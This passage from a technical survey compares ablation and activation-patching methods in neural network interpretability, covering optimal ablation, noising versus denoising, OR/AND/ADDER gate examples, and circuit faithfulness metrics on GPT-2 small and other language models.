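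Training a network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, can make zero a neutral value that carries no information. Zero ablation would then measure the effect of deleting a component fairly well. But retraining produces a different network from the one under study. The new network would also tend to be more redundant, because dropout favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

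### The constant with the smallest loss gap

To measure deletion on its own, Li and Janson first require the replacement value, whether fixed or random, to be statistically independent of the current input. They call such an ablation total. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because π(*x*) depends on *x*, and noise ablation is partial too. Replacing a value with the average that Wang and colleagues used is also partial, because they computed the average separately for each template, so it reveals which template the sentence came from.

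If one total ablation does more harm than another, the extra harm can't be due to the missing information, because that information is missing in both cases. Li and Janson therefore look for the total ablation that does the least harm. They measure harm by the loss gap Δ, the average divergence of the ablated model's predictions from those of the intact model. For a constant replacement *a*, the loss gap is

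$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_X\,L\big(f(X\mid h\leftarrow a),\,f(X)\big),$$

and optimal ablation uses the constant *â* that makes *g* as small as possible.

They then prove that no total ablation can have a smaller loss gap. Let *A* be the replacement value of any total ablation, possibly a random one. Consider only the runs in which *A* happens to equal some number *a*. Because *A* is independent of the input, these runs contain the same mixture of inputs as all the others, and their average loss is *g*(*a*). The loss gap over all runs is therefore an average of values of *g*, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value:

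$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_A\,[g(A)]\;\ge\;g(\hat a)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

In the example with the head that outputs 8 or 12, if the loss is the squared change, then *g*(*a*) = (*a* − 10)² + 4. Resampling gives an average loss of 8, since *g*(8) and *g*(12) are both 8, while the minimum is *g*(10) = 4. The proof does not cover partial ablations, because the inputs in the runs where such a replacement equals *a* may not be representative. This is how the noise in the example could produce a change of only 1.

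Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For each of the other methods, they divided each component's loss gap under optimal ablation by its gap under that method, then took the median ratio over all components.

| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median) | Average gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
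|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap comes from something other than missing information. The choice of method also affects which components seem to matter, since zero ablation and counterfactual ablation rank them only moderately alike. Li and Janson take the high correlation between optimal and counterfactual ablation as support for their method. The strength of that support depends on how good a standard counterfactual ablation is, and they note that it may leave useful information about the input in place.

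There is no formula for the best constant, so researchers must search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean activation and improves the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. If the search stops short of the true minimum, the measured gap is somewhat too large. Li and Janson restricted each head's constant to vectors the head can output, since an arbitrary vector could add something to the residual stream that the head never would.

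Even the best constant can give later components false information. If a component always conveys something strong and exact about the input, there may be no value that later components treat as "unknown", so every constant will indicate some particular input.

### The case for the other methods

Zero ablation is the simplest method and the closest to the ordinary meaning of removal. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing a head with a fixed vector, whereas setting the head to zero has the same effect as deleting it, so zero ablation shows an engineer how the model would behave without that head. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used this to shrink a model in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. But as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

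*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because, in preliminary experiments, the feasible versions of mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when their whole output, including the constant part, is removed.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output. If the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared error, the mean is also the optimal constant, as in the example above. When the later computation is not linear, mean ablation can be a poor choice. Suppose the next layer outputs the distance between the head's output and 10. The result is 2 for both kinds of input, whether the head outputs 8 or 12. Mean ablation inserts 10 and changes the result to 0, which never occurs in the intact network. Resampling the head's output, or replacing it with a constant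 8 or 12, leaves the result at 2.

A mean also depends on which inputs go into it. If a head outputs 8 on English text and 12 on French text, its mean over English sentences is 8, and inserting that mean into an English sentence has no effect. The mean over equal numbers of English and French sentences is 10, and inserting it might hurt the model's performance. Averaging separately at each token position can also fail to remove anything. When IOI sentences differ in length, only the longest one reaches the last position, so the average there is that sentence's own activation, and substituting it changes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by averaging the late positions together.

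The main argument for resampling is that it inserts only values that the component really produces. McGrath and colleagues call it "probably the most principled" of the methods for this reason. But it is also noisy. When they inserted activations from 15 other prompts, the effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt, so reliable results need many samples.

Counterfactual ablation is more precise, because it can change one fact without changing anything else. Li and Janson regard it as probably the best of the earlier methods when a good partner sentence exists. It works best when the two sentences match token for token, which is hard to arrange outside artificial tasks. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so each activation from there on would be replaced with one from the wrong word. Resampling has the same weakness.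 Its loss is fairly low on the sentences about years, which all share a template, and much higher on IOI sentences, which don't.

Noise ablation needs no partner sentence and became widely known as a way of locating facts in language models, but it removes an uncertain amount of information. Li and Janson compared it with a fitted constant on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent, while the constant lowered it to 8.7 per cent. They then restored the original output of five attention layers at a time at the last token, and found that the constant separated the important layers from the others more sharply. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, but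 no group of layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise.

### What a constant can hide

In *Causal scrubbing* (2022), which describes a method for testing explanations of a network, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prefer resampling to zero and mean ablation. Two of their three objections are that zero and mean ablation can insert values the component never takes, and that these values can change the measured performance in either direction. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives higher answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will make the component look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, and harmful on data where it usually guesses too low.

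Their third objection also applies to optimal ablation. They describe a model that normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned through dropout to use M3 when M2 outputs 0. Suppose that M2 normally outputs 1 or −1 equally often, that the answer is M2's output, and that M3 supplies the right answer whenever M2 outputs 0. Mean ablation sets M2's output to its mean, 0, which activates M3 and leaves the answer unchanged. Resampling gives M2 the wrong sign half of the time, so the mean squared change is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The optimal constant is also 0, because no other constant has a gap of zero, so optimal ablation hides M2's role too.

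Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the model was not using for the task. They think this is unlikely to happen much on complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small seems to keep some spare mechanisms, such as the Backup Name Movers.

Optimal ablation and resampling partly measure different things. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a component's information, and in the example it correctly shows that the model can do without M2. It does not show whether the intact model uses M2. Resampling shows that later components respond to M2's output, but the size of the damage is a poor measure of how much the model depends on the information, because much of the damage comes from the false value. If the gap is close to zero under optimal ablation but large under resampling,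 the component may have a backup, or it may carry no useful information and do harm only when its value is wrong. A researcher would need a further experiment to tell which.

### Comparisons in larger models

When researchers compared zero and mean ablation in larger models in 2025 and 2026, the two methods often identified the same components, though the size of the effects could differ. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Zero ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3, with standard deviations of about 6 across four data samples. On plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6 points.

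*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests one reason why zero and mean ablation can give similar results. The study ablated the 1 per cent of units most responsive to various points of grammar in seven models, once with zeros and once with a mean activation, and correlated the resulting drops in performance. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the mean activations were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two ablations inserted nearly the same value, and their agreement does not independently confirm either. In GPT-2, mean activations are often clearly different from zero. The large gap that Li and Janson found between zero and optimal ablation in GPT-2 small may therefore be smaller in some newer models.

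The same explanation holds for damage to weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT with either zero or the average of their matrix. The two replacements had nearly the same effect because the averages were tiny compared with the weights.

Counterfactual ablation can give much larger effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons that support language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and measured accuracy on those tasks and on other kinds of tasks.

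| Method | Drop on language tasks | Drop on other tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 19.6 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 12.1 |

All three methods support the claim that these neurons matter mainly for language, but quoting only the ratio of 49 would make the separation look nearly five times as sharp as it is under mean ablation. A likely reason for the high ratio is that the counterfactual value came from an alternative input and pushed the model towards a different answer, like the swap of 8 and 12 that gave a change of 16. In Li and Janson's IOI test, the altered names were random, and the average counterfactual gap was smaller than the zero-ablation gap.

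The replacement method can change the measured size of an effect even when the ranking of components stays the same. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested its recall of facts. The first MLP block ranked first under zero, mean and swapped activations, but the sizes of the effects depended on the method. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) replaced everything outside a selected group of heads in Llama models with one and three billion parameters, and found that zero ablation was harsher than mean ablation and gave more variable results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) suggests that scores for whole circuits are unstable partly because each replacement value changes the conditions in which the remaining parts work. Optimal ablation does not always help. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that IOI circuits still often disagreed with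 the full model when this method was used.

### Removing more than the component

A good replacement value is not enough if the intervention also affects something besides the component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a programming error in which code sets part of an attention layer's output to zero after the layer has mixed its heads, so it doesn't isolate any of them. The padding token that some programs place before every sentence can cause a subtler problem. Heads may attend to it when no other token stands out, and its activations are the same for every input. Li and Janson don't replace these activations, because doing so would remove part of the network's mechanism without removing any information about the sentence.

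In transformers, removing a component also rescales what the other components contributed, because layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. If removing a head reduces that length from 5 to 4, the next component receives everything left in the stream a quarter larger than before.

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) shows how large an error a shared calculation can cause. The experiments used convolutional networks, in which each layer computes the value at one position from a small window of neighbouring positions. One network had to label each of 4,096 positions along a simulated chromosome with the population it came from. Its nine blocks successively widened the window of positions that could affect each label, from 9 with one block to 2,049 with all nine. The natural way to find out what the wide window contributes is to remove the blocks that provide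 it.

But the blocks also contained normalisation layers, some of which worked on the whole sequence at once. Such a layer turns the value *x*ₜ at position *t* into

$$z_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions, and γ and β are learned numbers. Because μ and σ depend on every position, each *z*ₜ contains a trace of the whole sequence, however narrow the window is. Changing one distant position hardly affects *z*ₜ, so testing positions one at a time would make this path seem negligible. Yet if labels come in long runs, the overall average almost settles the label at every position. On an artificial task of this kind, a network with a window of 9 positions reached an accuracy of 0.967. The best possible accuracy from all 4,096 positions was 0.976, while 9 positions alone would have allowed only about 0.548.

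Tian removed all blocks but the first and measured the loss of accuracy. Each block adds its output to its input, just as an attention head adds to the residual stream, so removing a block required no further choice of replacement value. Tian then trained a new network with only the first block. Removal lowered accuracy by 0.3511, while the retrained network was 0.0423 less accurate than the original, a ratio of 8.3. On real human DNA the losses were 0.2919 and 0.0181, a ratio of 16.1.

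Part of any such difference could arise because a new network adapts to having fewer blocks. To separate this from the effect of the shared path, Tian repeated the comparison with the same task and architecture, changing only the normalisation.

| Normalisation | Whole-sequence path when the network runs | Cost by removal | Cost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
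| Separate for each position | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Batch, with averages stored from training | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Instance, over the whole sequence | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group, over channels and the whole sequence | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

Removing blocks and retraining without them give nearly the same result when the network has no path across the sequence. When it has one, the results differ by about a factor of ten, because removing the blocks also removes their normalisation layers and cuts part of the path. The retrained network could still get the summary through its one block. The error also affected comparisons between tasks. When Tian removed only the later blocks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest. In retrained networks it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Removal alone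 would therefore suggest that hard tasks depend far more on a wide window than easy ones do, which retraining does not support.

The large loss after removal shows that the trained network did depend on those blocks. But it is a mistake to attribute the loss to their wide windows, because each block also contained part of the normalisation. In Mackie's terms, the experiment showed the effect of a cluster of factors, and someone named one of them as the cause. Tian does not recommend retraining as a general replacement for ablation, which remains the right method when removing a component removes nothing else.

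The result applies most directly to networks that normalise across positions and to tasks with long runs of the same label. Language models normalise each position separately, and their attention heads already connect positions. In Tian's test of a transformer, changing the type of normalisation shifted accuracy by no more than 0.0025. For networks that normalise across positions, Tian recommends training another network that normalises each position separately and repeating the removal there. If the result changes, the first measurement included the effect of normalising across positions.

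## Necessary parts and sufficient parts

The claim that an attention head causes a behaviour can mean that the head is necessary for it or sufficient for it. A head is necessary if the behaviour fails when a researcher removes the head and leaves the rest of the network in place. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when the researcher restores or keeps the head and disables the rest. Each experiment tests the head with the rest of the network in only one state, so the results don't show that the behaviour never occurs without the head or always occurs with it.

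### Noising and denoising

Researchers can test whether a part is necessary and whether it is sufficient with activation patching, which saves an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", where the answer is "Paris". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change.

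Noising runs the network on the normal input but replaces an activation with the one from the altered input, as counterfactual ablation does. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising does the reverse, putting an activation from the normal input into a run on the altered input. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

Both experiments reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the components that identify the politician, but not the ones that establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. An activation that passes the denoising test is therefore sufficient only in a run that already contains everything the prompts share.

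### Three networks with two parts

Suppose that heads A and B each output 1 on the normal input and 0 on the altered input, and that a later component combines their outputs, *a* and *b*. In an OR network, the component outputs the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*, so either head is enough. In an AND network, it outputs *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so both heads are needed. In an ADDER network, it outputs 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*, so the heads' effects add up. All three networks output 1 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one.

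Noising A leaves *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The OR network still outputs 1, the AND network outputs 0, and the ADDER network outputs 0.3. Denoising A gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the three networks output 1, 0 and 0.7 respectively.

| Network | Loss from noising A | Loss from noising B | Gain from denoising A | Gain from denoising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
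| ADDER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Noising misses both parts of the OR network, denoising misses both parts of the AND network, and either method finds the parts of the ADDER network. Noising head A in the OR network leaves head B at its normal value, which is enough to produce the output. In the AND network, denoising A doesn't restore the output because B still has its altered value. Noising A and denoising B produce the same state in these small networks, so the loss from one and the gain from the other add up to 1. A head can therefore be removed without loss only if the other head is sufficient by itself.

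Denoising is more misleading when the parts work one after another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination of the two words. The altered prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour, but of these, only denoising the neuron restores it. The neuron's saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so this result doesn't show that the neuron produces the behaviour alone. For the same reason, restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer would bring back any behaviour of any transformer.

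A researcher can separate the steps with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. In the example, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. In a noising test, the researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact.

### Gates in a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply this analysis to edges, the connections between components. They treat the edges entering a component as AND, OR or ADDER gates and claim that any circuit is a combination of these. This claim is too strong, because a component that has an effect only while another is inactive fits none of the three.

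Their first corollary generalises the table above. Noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. How much each recovers of the remaining gate type depends on the search method. A greedy search removes one edge at a time and leaves it out if the output changes little. In the OR network, removing A's edge has no effect, but then removing B's edge reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Faster methods estimate an edge's effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a very small change. In the OR network, *a* + *b* is 2 on the normal input, far above the point where the output stops rising, so both gradients are zero and the search misses both heads.

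The second corollary describes the smallest circuits that can pass each kind of test. To perform the task on its own, a circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. For its removal to destroy the behaviour, a circuit needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. A search for a small circuit that passes one test will therefore tend to drop edges that matter for the other.

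To find the gates in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues ran a noising search and a denoising search for about the same number of edges. They classed edges that only the noising search found as AND, edges that only the denoising search found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. On the IOI task, they then removed one or two edges entering the same component, repeating this 30 times for each component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge did little damage, but this was expected because the noising search had already passed over these edges.

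Chen and colleagues also combined the two searches to look for more complete circuits. On IOI and two other tasks, removing a combined circuit harmed the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, for sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The combined circuits also varied less between searches with different random seeds. For one search method on IOI, two noising circuits of 5,000 edges differed by about 510 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits. But the combined circuits performed about as well as the noising circuits when run on their own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage, and regard the contribution as mostly theoretical.

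In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different ones. One would expect this if OR gates join alternatives and AND gates join steps that depend on each other. The proportions of each gate varied with the search method, so the experiments don't show how common each is in GPT-2 small. A greedy search found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while a method that learns which edges to keep found many more ADDER edges.

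### Causes that a single removal misses

Ablation relies on a counterfactual theory of causation. In this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur with the cause but not without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers who take this theory for granted will make two kinds of error.

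One error is to miss causes when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it. None of these causes passes the counterfactual test by itself, just as removing one of the two nails that hold up a picture doesn't make it fall. Mueller thinks this is rare in ordinary life but likely in neural networks, where a layer contains many neurons with similar effects. In his example, two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum, so removing either one makes little difference, as in the OR network.

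The other error is to assume that if X depends on Y and Y depends on Z, then X depends on Z. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The same thing happens in a network if head A outputs 1, head B copies A's output, and the final output is 1 + *b* − *a*, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two heads. With both heads intact, the final output is 1. Ablating B reduces it to 0, and ablating A reduces B's output to 0. But ablating A leaves the final output at 1, because A's direct effect and its effect through B cancel.

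Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together rule this out: A can produce every value B can take, and every path from A to the output passes through B. The example fails the second condition because A also has a direct path to the output. Mueller expects the conditions to fail for most neurons and heads, because a layer of *n* neurons between two others creates *n* different paths. Every path does pass through the residual stream as a whole, but it is too large to interpret as a single component.

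If researchers keep only the components that change the final output, they may not learn how the model builds its intermediate results. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M. One of its parts was a direction in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but the circuit included no components that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this direction's activation instead of on the logits. The new circuit led from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. It also contained a detector of numbered citations, which may be there only because of the texts in the sample. Searching for such local effects explains more of the mechanism but also produces larger circuits with more parts of doubtful relevance.

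Restoring parts as well as removing them partly solves the problem of overdetermination. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing both for pairs of matching prompts. Mueller extends this to other inputs by proposing that researchers also inject a high activation where a component is normally inactive. This approach would find both heads of the OR network. It works less well for a backup head that stays idle until another head fails, because an activation saved from a normal run contains little of what the backup can do. Researchers can find such a head only after removing the one it replaces.

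Removing several parts together finds both necessary and sufficient parts if the researcher happens to choose the right set. The attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the sets get larger.

How much this matters depends on how often networks contain true OR gates. Mueller concedes that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He replies that researchers normally keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can still miss many small contributions. They may also miss mainly certain kinds of information, if networks store some kinds more redundantly than others. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small look like examples of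 overdetermination, but an edge is classified as OR when it passes one threshold and fails another, so it may be only partly redundant.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablating the same part can lead to different conclusions about how much it matters. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model in which several parts each add a number and the sign of the total determines the decision. Suppose each of two parts contributes −0.5 on the current input and 1 on another input, so the totals are −1 and 2. Patching one part from the other input changes the total to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating that part instead changes the total to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. The same is true of the other part.

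In general, if part *i* contributes *cᵢ*(*x*) on the current input *x* and *cᵢ*(*x*′) on the other input, the two interventions change the total by

$$\text{patching: } c_i(x')-c_i(x), \qquad \text{ablation: } -c_i(x).$$

The effect of patching a part depends on how much the part's contribution differs between the inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on the size of that contribution on the current input. Either quantity can be large while the other is small.

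Khemais attributes the disagreement between patching and ablation to redundancy, but it can occur with only one part. If that part contributes −0.5 and a constant supplies another −0.5, patching still brings the total to 0.5 and ablation still leaves it at −0.5. The patch inserts evidence for the opposite decision, while the ablation only removes evidence for the current one. Li and Janson described this difference between inserting false information and deleting information.

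Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing its output weights has the same effect as removing the same directions from its activation. In five trained networks, the results of the two procedures never differed by more than a hundred-thousandth of a logit. So the fact that his ablations edit the network's weights doesn't explain the disagreement either.

The disagreement also appeared in a small transformer trained to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker indicated whether the token in the query was the key itself or a stand-in that the network first had to translate. Patching the output of the first MLP block between the two formats changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases, and the median shift was 1.043 times the full difference between the runs. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding the same site, the network still answered 57 per cent of the stand-in queries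 correctly. Nearly all its errors came from treating the stand-in as the key. The site was thus enough to switch the network between formats, but most translations did not require it. The failure rate of 43 per cent is still large, so the site was not dispensable either.

### Testing a whole circuit

Researchers also ask whether a whole circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists four possible experiments, two to test necessity and two to test sufficiency.

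| Input | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Noise the circuit | The behaviour fails | Necessity |
| Altered | Denoise everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |
| Normal | Noise everything else | The behaviour continues | Sufficiency |
| Altered | Denoise the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |

The two tests of sufficiency are not equivalent. Restored components also send their normal signals to components outside the circuit, and those components may help produce the answer. Noising all the edges outside the circuit prevents this.

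Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference when the model runs with only the stated components intact. The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For their circuit of 26 attention heads, this gap is 0.46, or 13 per cent of *F*(*M*).

But a faithful circuit may be only one of several alternatives. In the OR network, a circuit consisting of head A alone outputs 1, just as the full network does. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after the same removals. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

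$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where *C* \ *K* means the circuit without *K*. If *K* is head A, nothing remains of the circuit and its output is 0, but head B keeps the full network's output at 1. The score of 1 reveals that the circuit is missing an alternative.

A circuit can also contain components that do nothing. Minimality requires that, for each component *v*, there is some set *K* of other components in the circuit such that removing *v* after *K* makes a large difference. In the complete OR circuit, removing A first has no effect, but removing it after B does, so A belongs in the circuit.

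A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores. A greedy search for the worst subset found scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is seriously incomplete for some removals. Every component passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

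Their comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. The simpler circuit had no Backup or Negative Name Movers, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By faithfulness alone, it would look at least as good as the larger circuit. But when they removed whole classes of heads, the full model compensated much better than the simpler circuit did, which showed that the simpler circuit was less complete than the larger one. The greedy search, however, found similarly large failures in both circuits.

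Some later researchers define "completeness" differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, call a circuit complete if removing it destroys the behaviour, which is a test of necessity. In the AND network, a circuit containing only head A passes that test even though it is missing head B.

### Scores that change with the method

Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness also depends on choices that can look like technical details. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or edges, which replacement value to use, and whether to treat token positions separately. They must also choose the input and the set to overwrite, as in the table of four experiments. No two of seven earlier studies had made all these choices the same way.

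Wang and colleagues got their score of 87 per cent by mean-ablating heads and treating token positions separately. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. With separate token positions, the median was well above 100 per cent, so the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resampling tended to lower the scores, ablating at every position lowered them further, and some combinations gave scores below zero. The edge test with separate positions matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, so its high score is a problem for the proposed circuit as well as for the measure.

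The score also depends on how it is averaged across sentences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75 + 150)/2, or 112.5 per cent. When the full model's logit difference on a sentence is close to zero, that sentence's percentage can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. The average may therefore be near 100 per cent even when the circuit and the model disagree on many sentences.

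The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence (BABA) than when it came second (ABBA). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for four circuits found automatically on different kinds of IOI sentence. Their faithfulness was between −0.47 and −0.12 on ABBA sentences and between −0.02 and 0.20 on BABA sentences, whichever sentences the search had used.

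Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One of its edges carries useful information only about token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three search algorithms had seemed to make errors on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the search and the reference answer used the same kind of ablation. Similarly, in the IOI task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation can leave that decision outside the circuit.

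*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to read. The paper checks these circuits with mean ablation. It also reports early results on causal scrubbing, a harder test, where satisfying even one of the two conditions was much more difficult.

### What later benchmarks changed

*MIB* standardised the evaluation in 2025 by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. It reports two scores. If *f*(*Cₖ*) is the share of the model's performance that remains in a circuit containing a fraction *k* of the network, they are

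$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Researchers approximate these areas by measuring *f* at a few circuit sizes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) lists ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it. A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0. If *f* is 0.8 for circuits smaller than half the network and 1.2 for larger ones, CMD is 0.2 but CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size.

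*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help performance and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. The two scores address which circuit size to use and how to treat values above 100 per cent. But both test only what the circuit can do while the rest of the network is ablated, so a circuit with only one of two OR parts would still score perfectly.

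*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests sufficiency by measuring accuracy with only the circuit intact, and necessity by measuring it with only the rest of the network intact. It also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 circuits ranked above all their random sets, but the random sets are weak controls because their edges rarely form an unbroken path from input to output.

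*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) pairs faithfulness with a measure called kill, the effect of patching the circuit divided by the effect of patching all the components under study. The OR, AND and ADDER networks show how the two measures complement each other when the proposed circuit contains only head A.

| Network | Faithfulness of A alone | Kill of A alone |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 |
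| ADDER | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With either measure alone, an incomplete circuit would pass in one of these networks. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* shows that the two measures can also give conflicting results in a trained model. In the Llama model with three billion parameters, keeping only a comparison group of heads labelled "Near-zero" and replacing all other heads with zeros preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet removing this group did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that faithfulness under zero ablation can be high because of redundancy, or because the ablation removed other heads that had been interfering.

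## Whether a component serves one behaviour in particular

A component can be necessary for a behaviour because it is necessary for everything the network does, as the first MLP block of GPT-2 small may be. To show that a component serves one behaviour in particular, a researcher also has to show that removing it harms that behaviour more than it harms others, a property called specificity.

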